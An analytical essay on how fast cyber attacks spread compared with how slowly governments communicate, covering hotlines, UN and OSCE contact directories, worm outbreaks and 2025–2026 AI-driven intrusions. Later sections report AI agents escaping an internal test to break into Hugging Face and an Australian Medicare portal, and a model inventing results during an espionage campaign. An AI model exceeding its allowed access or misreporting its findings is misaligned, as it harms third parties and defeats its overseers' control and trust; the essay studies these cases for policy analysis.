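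Chinese thinking also has a less defensive side. Chinese experts have described crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and China's armed forces have developed a concept of "effective control", which can include deliberate escalation. Some American critics go further. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Honolulu, argued that another hotline would give false hope because Beijing treats such lines as tools for manipulation. Michael Green, who advised the White House on Asia, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that the Chinese military "has never been interested in these channels".

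Green's claim is too strong, since the 2020 call got through and China has repeatedly negotiated new channels after crises. Talks on the presidential link followed the Taiwan Strait confrontation of 1996, and the two sides set up a working group on crisis communications after a bad year in 2020. Freeman and McFarland's reading fits this pattern better. Beijing seems to value the negotiations as a way to repair relations, while leaving open whether it will answer the next call.

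A change in procedure might help if the trouble is mainly that nobody on duty has permission to speak. For example, a junior officer could use a text line to confirm receipt without replying. But no procedure will produce an answer that Chinese leaders are withholding on purpose. The balloon case suggests a deliberate refusal, because the Defence Ministry publicly explained that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. An official who was merely waiting for instructions would not have announced that. The twelve-hour wait in 2001 looks more like officials deciding how to respond, though it is hard for outsiders to distinguish that from a deliberate silence.

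The successful call of 2020 is compatible with both. Chinese leaders apparently wanted to hear from Milley because they thought American military action might be imminent. But their worries had already reached the Pentagon through unofficial contacts, known as Track 2, in which retired officers and scholars can talk without committing their governments. The short call may therefore have come at the end of a much longer exchange, which would have given the Chinese leaders time to decide how to treat an American reassurance.

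Some evidence suggests that Beijing becomes more willing to talk as the danger rises. According to a separate article in War on the Rocks, Chinese leaders avoid risking a major escalation with a strong opponent unless they feel able to raise and lower tension at will. A sudden cyber attack could remove that sense of control and give them a reason to answer the hotline. It would also leave less time for the consultation that apparently has to happen before they answer.

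How a call is received also depends on who is asking whom. In 2020 the Americans were offering reassurance to a government that feared them. An American president who asked whether China had caused a blackout would be questioning a suspect. His reception would probably be closer to the one the Americans got in 2016, when they wanted China to return a drone it had seized. In 2014, after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged links to the armed forces, China suspended its part in the two countries' working group on cybersecurity, the forum meant for discussing such disputes.

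### Contact points for cyber incidents

A government that cannot reach a rival's leaders about a cyber incident can try lower-ranking officials. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, has a network for this purpose, set up under the confidence-building measures it began adopting in 2013. According to a 2023 OSCE booklet, all but one member had named at least one contact point, an official or office for other states to approach. Some are policy officials and others are technical specialists. Eighty-six of them, from 51 states, attended the OSCE's fourth annual gathering in Vienna.

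The OSCE secretariat tests the network with communication checks. In the simplest, a contact answers an easy question, which shows that the address is current. In the hardest, contacts from several countries work through a scenario together, which is closer to a real incident. The booklet describes these tasks but not their results, so it doesn't show how quickly people reply. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, surveyed similar networks and found that only a few secretariats measured response times. It also warned that contact details may go out of date.

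The first cyber notification through the OSCE concerned SolarWinds, an American company whose software updates intruders had used to get into government and corporate networks. The tampered updates went out from the spring of 2020, but a security firm discovered them only that December, so for most of the year the victims had nothing to report through any network of contacts. Washington later blamed Russian foreign intelligence, and Moscow denied it. The case shows that states can use the OSCE's procedures for a serious intrusion, but the espionage had gone on for months, so sending the notification a few hours earlier or later would have made little difference to its value.

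The United Nations opened a similar directory for the whole world on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had named contacts. Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces the idea to a UN expert report of 2013, eleven years earlier. By October 2025 more than 120 states had joined, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

Every six months, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sends a "ping test", an unannounced e-mail asking each contact to confirm receipt. The UN publishes results from these checks. Dominioni says contacts had 24 hours to reply to the first test, in June 2024, while the UN official who reported on the tests gave the limit as 48. The official's figures for the second test, on 10 December 2024, appear in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

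| Result of the December 2024 test | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts who replied within 48 hours | 179 of 281 | 64% |
| Contacts who replied late | 22 of 281 | 8% |
| Contacts who never replied | 67 of 281 | 24% |
| States where every contact replied | 46 of 112 | 41% |
| States where only some contacts replied | 46 of 112 | 41% |
| States where no contact replied | 20 of 112 | 18% |

The contact figures add up to 268, which leaves 13 people unaccounted for, but the general picture is still clear. About a third of the people in the directory missed the deadline or never answered. But a government in trouble may need to reach only one person, and at least one contact replied in 92 of the 112 states, although some of those replies may have been late.

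The figures group together everyone who answered within two days, so they do not show whether a contact replied in ten minutes or 47 hours. The test may make the directory look slower than it would be in an emergency, because it took place close to the Christmas holidays and some messages may have gone to junk folders. But the contacts only had to confirm that they had received an e-mail, which is much easier than answering for their government's part in an attack.

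A more realistic exercise followed in March 2025, when contacts spent three hours online exchanging information about a fictional incident. Such a session can teach officials whom to call and what to ask, but it can't reproduce the days their superiors might spend arguing about the answer. Participants also have no reason to hide what a fictional government has done.

The UN arrangement does not oblige states to answer. According to Dominioni, governments insisted that the directory stay voluntary and respect their sovereignty. Mandatory message templates lacked wide support, and some states raised concerns about adding a platform for sharing information in real time. Their reluctance was understandable. A compulsory form could force a government to reveal what it knew about its own weaknesses, and some states objected to any use of the directory to pass political judgement on others.

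Small countries also worry about having enough staff. Vanuatu's delegate said at a July 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, that the same handful of officials often have to run all of these channels at once. For a ministry with three cyber officials, another contact list may only mean another inbox to watch at night. The Permanent Mission of Australia likewise asked that month that the directory not create "unreasonable expectations of response".

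Argentina's delegate told the same meeting that periodic ping tests would not be enough, because states also need the confidence to use the directory when it matters. Tonga offered an example of that confidence. After an attack on its health system in 2025, it got help quickly through existing relationships with partners, and it later named the culprit jointly with Australia and New Zealand. But asking partners for help is much easier than asking a rival for an explanation.

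### What a faster line would save

An instant link would have done almost nothing to shorten the twelve hours that the Chinese Foreign Ministry took to respond in 2001, and it saves no time if the other government refuses to answer. After Wei turned down Austin's call in February 2023, the defence link did not return to normal use until after the two presidents met that November, a nine-month gap that no plausible equipment fault would explain.

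A faster line is still worth having between governments whose officials are ready to use it. Saving a few minutes could matter to Washington and Moscow in a crisis like that of 10 June 1967, when both leaders were available and answering each other. Washington and Beijing would save more time by agreeing in peacetime on who may answer a call and what that person may say before the leadership has met. International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, similarly recommends that the two governments make better use of the hotlines they already have.

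A refusal to respond does less harm to a written reassurance, which needs no reply, than to a telephone call or a question. Jiang could keep Clinton waiting for days by not coming to the telephone, but he could have read a written explanation whenever he chose, provided an aide was willing to put it on his desk.

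## How fast self-spreading code does its damage

The fastest cyber attacks on record are worms, because a worm spreads without further human commands after its release. Researchers have timed a few outbreaks closely, so we can compare their speed with the minutes or days that messages between states take.

### How a worm grows

Each machine that a worm infects starts looking for others to infect. In the simplest design, it tries random Internet addresses and installs a copy of the worm on any computer it finds with the right flaw. The number of infected machines grows exponentially while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected. Growth later levels off because more of the attempts reach machines that already carry the worm.

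Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described this with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a closed population:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

Here t is time, and a is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, from 0 to 1. K is the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per unit of time at the start, when nearly every target is clean. The factor (1 − a) is the share still clean, so growth slows as it shrinks. The solution is

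a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where e is about 2.718 and T is the time at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. While a is small, the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / K, or about 0.693 / K. The equation assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, that every copy works at the same speed, and that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak. All three are only roughly true.

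The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Suppose it started from one of them.

1. K = 0.693 / 8.5 = 0.0815 per second, or about 4.9 per minute.
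2. The ratio of infected to clean machines, a / (1 − a), starts at 1/74,999 and grows by a factor of e^(Kt). When 90 per cent of the machines have the worm, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.
3. So e^(Kt) = 9 × 74,999, or about 675,000, and t = ln(675,000) / K = 13.42 / 0.0815, or about 165 seconds.

On this calculation, Slammer took 138 seconds to reach half of its targets and only 27 more to reach 90 per cent, a total of two and three-quarter minutes.

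Moore and colleagues found that in the real outbreak, Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes rather than three, because its copies competed for network capacity. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average, so 75,000 copies would have made 300 million attempts a second. The actual rate peaked at 55 million after about three minutes, because the networks could carry no more.

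Moore and colleagues also estimate K at about seven per minute. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double every 5.9 seconds, and 90 per cent of vulnerable machines would be infected in just under two minutes. The two figures can't both be right, but the slower one fits the number of attempts better. If 75,000 of the Internet's 4.3 billion addresses belong to vulnerable machines, a copy that tries 4,000 addresses a second finds about 4.2 of those machines a minute.

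### From fourteen hours to ten minutes

Code Red, a worm that used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, spread eighteen months before Slammer and much more slowly. It infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002). At its peak it infected over 2,000 machines a minute. Moore and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the outbreak with a growth rate of 1.6 per hour, and Staniford's group got 1.8 using data from a different network. At these rates, the number of infected computers doubled every 23 to 26 minutes, although the later Slammer studies give a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red.

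Slammer spread faster than Code Red mostly because of how its copies searched for new machines. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, so an infected computer made about 11 attempts a second. Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, which could infect a vulnerable machine without any reply. An infected computer could send these packets as fast as its connection allowed, and the researchers saw one make 26,000 attempts a second.

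Moore and colleagues found no evidence for or against the involvement of Chinese hackers in Code Red, but an official in Washington could easily have suspected China. The worm left the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some of the websites it infected, and its code included an attack on the White House website. It appeared about three months after the collision between the American EP-3 aircraft and a Chinese fighter. The first version seems to have started from three machines, which Moore and colleagues placed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in Atlanta and in the Chinese city of Foshan.

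Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. It began just before half past midnight on a Saturday, Washington time, and many network operators were blocking its packets within an hour. But Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) point out in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the first blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Blocking eased the congestion but did not reduce the number of infections. Slammer was unusually easy to block, because its packets were easy to recognise and used a port, a numbered entry point on a computer, that little other important traffic needed.

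The researchers concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, meaning software that detects worms and responds to them. Such software can block a port without anyone knowing which government, if any, released the worm. The case for automating defence is therefore much stronger than the case for automating retaliation, which depends on knowing who is responsible.

People noticed Slammer because it clogged their networks. The researchers estimate that if it had stopped searching after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days. Even a disruptive worm can go unexplained for hours. In 1988 the Morris worm brought computers across the United States to a near halt, and it had been loose for about six and a half hours when someone at Harvard posted a warning that there might be a virus on the Internet.

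A worm can finish spreading before any government knows it has a decision to make. If it spreads unnoticed in ten minutes and someone discovers it two days later, governments can't start deciding how to respond until then.

### Faster still, on paper

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had predicted speeds like Slammer's the year before. They noticed that a worm spends most of its time getting started. In the Slammer calculation, infecting the first 10,000 machines takes 115 of the 165 seconds. An attacker can skip most of this stage by drawing up a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets in advance. Each copy of the worm works through its part of the list and passes half of what remains to each machine it infects.

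In their simulation, what they called a Warhol worm, which combined a list of 10,000 targets with an efficient way of dividing up the search for more, infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They estimated that a "flash worm", with a list of almost every target on the Internet, could finish in under 30 seconds. They later decided that this estimate was far too cautious. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulation in which a flash version of Slammer reached 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds.

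Slammer confirmed the prediction about speed, but it searched for targets at random instead of using a list. The half-second figure is less alarming because it leaves out the time the attacker needs beforehand to find every vulnerable machine. Staniford and colleagues suggested that an attacker could do this by scanning the Internet slowly over several months, which would hardly attract attention. A scan over a very fast connection would take about two hours but be easier to notice.

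### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry spread in May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file-sharing software. Talos (2017), the security research group of the American company Cisco, wrote that it "spread like wildfire", a description that gives no rate to compare with Slammer's. There is a figure for NotPetya, which followed on 27 June, but it comes from a single company.

NotPetya infected 55,000 client computers and 7,000 servers at Maersk, the Danish shipping firm, within seven minutes, and by then it had more or less run out of targets. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, gave these numbers in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019). The code entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that firms in Ukraine use to file their taxes.

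NotPetya spread so fast through Maersk partly because of bad luck. The day before the attack, an administrator with rights over Maersk's whole network had logged on to the server that ran M.E.Doc. The malware stole those credentials and used them to spread from machine to machine, even though Maersk had installed the fix for the flaw WannaCry had used. Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 or 500 machines if administrators had not held such broad rights all the time. The speed of a worm inside an organisation therefore depends partly on how the organisation manages access to its network.

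The seven-minute figure is less certain than the ten minutes for Slammer. Banks gave it in a conference talk two years later, in which he also said that 7,000 servers were infected, more than the company's total of about 6,200. But the order of magnitude is plausible. Fortune (2017) reported a laboratory demonstration in which the malware also crossed a network within minutes, encrypting files as it went, and then forced the machines to restart.

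### Four clocks

It helps to time four parts of a worm attack separately: preparing it, spreading the code, causing harm and recovering. The famous figures of seven and ten minutes measure only how long the code took to spread.

| Clock | Code Red, 2001 | Slammer, 2003 | NotPetya, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Unknown; the flaw had been public for a month | Unknown; a fix for the flaw had existed for about six months | At least 74 days |
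| Spreading | Under 14 hours | About ten minutes | Seven minutes inside Maersk |
| Causing harm | Attack on the White House website, timed for the 20th to the 28th of the month | Congestion during the spread and afterwards | Machines wrecked early on, shipping disrupted for days |
| Recovering | Owners had fixed about a third of the machines by 1 August | Many networks blocked the traffic within an hour | Ten days to rebuild Maersk's systems |

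Self-spreading code does much of its harm while it spreads. With the Slammer worm, the spreading and the harm were nearly the same thing, because it carried no destructive instructions and did its damage by overloading networks. The overload caused flight cancellations, put cash machines out of action and disabled the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

The Code Red worm spread first and attacked later. At midnight UTC on 19 July it stopped spreading, as programmed, and began attacking the White House website. Two security engineers had analyzed the first version overnight on 13 July, and the code contained the date of the attack. A government that had read their analysis would have had about a week's notice.

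Preparing NotPetya took longer than the rest of the attack. Cisco's *The MeDoc Connection* describes how the attackers used stolen credentials to take control of the server that sent out M.E.Doc's updates. WeLiveSecurity's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) reports that the updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that installed the program. The first update went out 74 days before the attack. The attackers must have begun even earlier, since they probably needed access to the program's source code to build the backdoor.

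During those weeks, a government preparing a worm can decide what it would tell other countries if the code escaped, and who may send the message. The victim has time to prepare only if somebody finds the backdoor before the worm spreads.

Recovery was also slow. Maersk could not reopen its key applications until 3 July (Smith, 2017, *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*). The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, says that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would normally have expected to take six months (iTnews, *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*).

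Much of the eventual cost depended on what people did during that time. Maersk's employees processed containers by hand, and port authorities let the company move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards. Banks said that 95 per cent of the containers still arrived on time, though he put the lost revenue at $350 million. The computers were beyond saving after a few minutes, but the damage to trade built up over days, so the company still had time to limit it.

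Recovery can also be slow because people delay installing fixes. In the last week of July 2001, the number of machines with the fix for Code Red rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The share with the fix rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm returned.

### How typical the fast cases are

Researchers studied Code Red, Slammer and NotPetya closely because they were unusually large or fast, so these attacks are poor guides to the average cyber attack. The figures are also old. Faster connections would help a worm like Slammer spread today, but IPv6, the newer Internet addressing system, has far too many addresses for a worm to find targets by searching at random.

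State operations are usually slower and more selective. The SolarWinds intruders went undetected for most of a year, and the Russian officers who broke into the Democratic Party's computers were looking for particular documents. American prosecutors blame NotPetya on six officers of Russian military intelligence, but even that group did not always work quickly. Dark Reading's *Russian Military Officers Unmasked, Indicted for High-Profile Cyberattack Campaigns* describes a long campaign of deceptive e-mails that the group began in December 2017, six months after NotPetya.

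A worm that searches for targets at full speed produces traffic that defenders can recognise, so a spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's mail has good reason to go slowly. Staniford and colleagues thought a patient attacker could use a worm that passes between computers only when they connect in the course of normal use. It would take much longer to spread, but they argued that it could take over as many as ten million machines and be far harder to detect.

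Fast worms are also hard to aim. NotPetya entered through Ukrainian tax software and hit more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine, but it also reached Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Three of its victims together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020). A government that wants to damage one enemy without provoking others or hurting its own companies has reason to choose a slower method. If it releases a worm, it may soon have to explain the damage to countries it did not mean to attack.

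## How fast AI-driven operations move, and how late they are noticed

Computer worms spread within minutes long before AI systems carried out intrusions, so speed alone is not new. AI might make each action faster, let one group run many operations at once, or let an operation continue without a person approving each step. The first two would shorten the spread time. The third may do more to lengthen the channel time, because a government can't explain an intrusion that none of its people know about.

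### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

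Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. At the busiest times it made several requests a second, faster than any person could, and it worked on several targets at once. The human operators chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in.

The report gives typical times for two parts of the work, both of which took hours even at several requests a second. Finding a weakness and using it to get in took the model one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Taking data from a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

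Without an operator, the group would have saved at most twenty minutes on either part if someone was at the keyboard when the model needed approval. If the request arrived at midnight and the operator read it at eight in the morning, the saving would have been eight hours. Anthropic reports how long the operators worked but not how long approval requests went unanswered, so it is uncertain how much the human pauses slowed the operation.

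The operators also had reason to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it was describing 2025 models. The company also had some incentive to present the campaign as a turning point, since it promotes Claude as a tool for defenders and urges security teams to adopt AI.

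Anthropic gives no starting date for the campaign, so its total length is unknown. The investigation took ten days, during which the company closed accounts and warned victims as it identified them. Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers' requests ran through its service. If the attackers had run a model on their own computers, no AI company would have been able to notice.

### A test with 32 steps

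The British government's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network for testing models. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the attack.

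The results improved within weeks. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

Neither account gives a running time. The institute measures effort in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and allowed up to 100 million per attempt. Tokens do not convert neatly into hours, because a model reads much faster than it writes and has to wait for the programs it runs. The test therefore shows that a model can do about 20 hours of an expert's work unaided, but not how quickly.

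The institute also estimated, in February 2026, that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. A model that can complete a task that takes an expert twelve hours might finish it in ten minutes or two days.

The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. On a well-run network, an intruder who rushed through the steps might be noticed and lose access before finishing. The institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

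### The dispute over "machine speed"

The researcher who stopped WannaCry in 2017, writing as MalwareTech, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* that security companies use the phrase "machine speed" to sell products. MalwareTech says a language model is one of the slowest ways to automate anything. The leading models produce 30 to 400 tokens a second, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

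The best-known figures on how quickly intruders move come from CrowdStrike, an American company that sells protection against them. CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes, after first getting in, to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. It reports that the average for criminal intruders was 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The researcher MalwareTech points out that the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and finds little evidence that AI explains the later decline. MalwareTech thinks most networks are so easy to cross that an ordinary script could do it.

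MalwareTech also uses the British test as evidence against the hype, since the first version of Mythos Preview failed in seven of ten attempts on an undefended network. At $2,500 to $12,500 per attempt, each success would have cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people. This argument is weaker now that the newer version has succeeded six times in ten. If that version costs the same to run, each success would cost about $4,000 to $21,000.

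Those who disagree with the sceptics rely mainly on an intrusion in July 2026. Agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that can use software tools and carry out a task over many steps. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's own technical timeline, which describes thousands of small decisions "executed at machine speed".

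The same timeline lets us check that phrase. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 7,677 actions on the busiest day, 11 July. That is one every 11 seconds. By comparison, a single copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

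The true pace was higher, since these are only the actions that investigators could recover. But VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents shared the work, so each would have averaged only about 25 recovered actions in four and a half days, which is slow.

A better case for calling it fast depends on the number of attempts. Most of the 17,600 actions failed and led nowhere, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the rest gradually opened a way in. Hugging Face said that agents increase both the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed at which new paths replace failed ones. As a rough approximation:

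elapsed time = (attempts × time per attempt) / agents working at once + time spent waiting for people

Suppose an intruder has to make 6,000 attempts of two minutes each. One person working eight hours a day would need 25 working days. A hundred agents working at the same speed would need two hours. They would also work overnight and at weekends, and the busiest day at Hugging Face was a Saturday.

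This calculation is too favorable to the agents because it assumes that the attempts are independent. In a chain like the one in the British test, step 20 can't start until step 19 is finished, however many agents are available. Even so, according to OpenAI, the agents at Hugging Face went from running code on one machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

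On this evidence, MalwareTech is right about the speed of a single step but gives too little weight to how much agents can do in parallel. Thirteen hours is fast for such an intrusion, though Slammer spread far faster. Thirteen hours is also long enough for several hotline exchanges at the pace of June 1967. The comparison would change if an agent wrote and released a worm, which would spread as fast as any other.

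MalwareTech also observes that organisations lose much of their time after the alarm, while staff review it and decide who should act. Something similar happened at OpenAI, although the reviewers there worked for the company whose agents were causing the alarms.

### Nine days at Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which it published in August 2026.

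| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public Internet. |
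| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion has affected its data. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents, but it sees no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face. |
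| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI, whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and already attributes it to an autonomous AI system. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says that the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, which would put the detection on the Saturday. On either account, Hugging Face noticed within about two days. OpenAI recognised its own agents only nine days after they got in, a week after they had lost access.

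OpenAI's staff had received warnings in late May, when a team saw an agent using the Internet without permission, and again in the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. They responded to what they saw, and took the affected service offline on the day of the 5 July alert. But they treated the problem as internal to their research network, and nobody concluded that an outsider might need to know. OpenAI now concedes that some of these early signals could have led to a faster response.

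OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

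OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they were investigating the same event less than a day after learning what the other had found. Three days earlier, OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a worried customer. If they had compared technical evidence then, they might have found the link sooner, though Hugging Face may not yet have come across the server's name. Direct contact between technicians was therefore useful, but only after OpenAI had started examining its own agents.

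OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the attack never became a diplomatic matter. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says it would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had done the same. This is one commentator's guess, and the actual damage was limited, but his hypothetical is useful for testing how an inquiry over a hotline would work.

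If Washington had asked Beijing on 16 July whether China was responsible, and the message had arrived instantly, Chinese officials would have asked their AI companies. A company in OpenAI's position might have said no in good faith, and Beijing would then have issued a false denial that it believed. If the company discovered the truth four days later, a suspicious American official could have read the correction as an admission that Beijing had lied. The inquiry might also have prompted the company to search its records and find the agents sooner. Until the company had done that search, Beijing could safely have said only that it was still investigating.

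In the espionage campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so someone on the attacking side could have answered an inquiry truthfully, though they probably would not have.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June, three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

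| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal. | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier tests. | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the e-mail. | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security for the government. | 89 |
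| 19–20 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach. | 93–94 |
| 22 September | The agency contacts OpenAI for details. | 96 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public. | 98 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the dates on which the agency read the e-mail and first contacted OpenAI, based on the Guardian's reporting. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* covers the steps inside the government on 15 September and the following weekend.

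The intrusion went unnoticed for about 58 days. The government's own systems missed it, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face affair had prompted the company to review old tests. Officials felt no pressure to respond during those weeks because they did not know about the intrusion.

OpenAI then knew about the incident for about 26 days before the Australians did. The company said it spent this time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It had wanted to give the agencies a full account, but has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In mid-August, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a holding message saying that something had happened and which page to check.

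The e-mail probably took seconds to arrive, but it went to an inbox that staff checked once a day and took another nine or ten days to reach the prime minister's office. Like Norway's letter about its rocket, it reached the right government well before it reached the people who needed it. The channel time was about five weeks, counted from the first alarm, which was OpenAI's discovery in mid-August. Roughly three quarters of that time passed before OpenAI sent anything.

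The low stakes may explain part of the delay. The portal held national statistics rather than patients' records, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen any such records. If an agent had shut down a hospital, the company running it would presumably have telephoned, and the hospital would have noticed on its own. Late discovery also happens without AI, as the SolarWinds case showed. But the SolarWinds intruders knew what they were doing, whereas nobody at OpenAI knew for two months that its agent had entered a foreign government's system.

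Finding out the full extent of the breach took even longer. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, he warned that the agent might also have affected three other government health websites but, according to Jose and Thomas, could not yet confirm this.

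## How long governments have before they must respond

Fast damage forces a fast decision only if a government would lose its chance to respond by waiting. Officials in Canberra did not have to act within an hour of receiving OpenAI's e-mail about the Medicare breach, and no government had to respond to NotPetya before its victims had rebuilt their computers. A warning of incoming missiles is the clearest case in which leaders do lose something by waiting. Many people who warn about cyber attacks assume that governments face a similar deadline.

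### The arithmetic of missile warning

A land-based missile can fly between Russia and the United States in less than thirty minutes. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, subtract from this the time that American crews need to carry out a launch order, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for missiles on submarines. To launch before the Russian missiles land, a president would have to give the order within these limits:

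- land-based missiles: 30 − 2 = 28 minutes
- submarine missiles: 30 − 12 = 18 minutes

Part of this time passes before the president can begin to decide. Warning crews have to detect the launch and judge whether it is real, and senior commanders then have to explain the options. Brown and Lewis cite a 2012 estimate by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, that the president would have at most twelve minutes to decide. In the eighteen-minute case, a president who took all twelve would leave six minutes for the other steps.

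Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, estimates that an intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes' warning, and that hypersonic missiles, or missiles fired from submarines or from within the region, might give only minutes. With 15 minutes' warning, the same subtraction leaves 13 minutes for land-based missiles and 3 for those on submarines. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information. A president who gets more reports in the same 12 minutes has less time to read each one.

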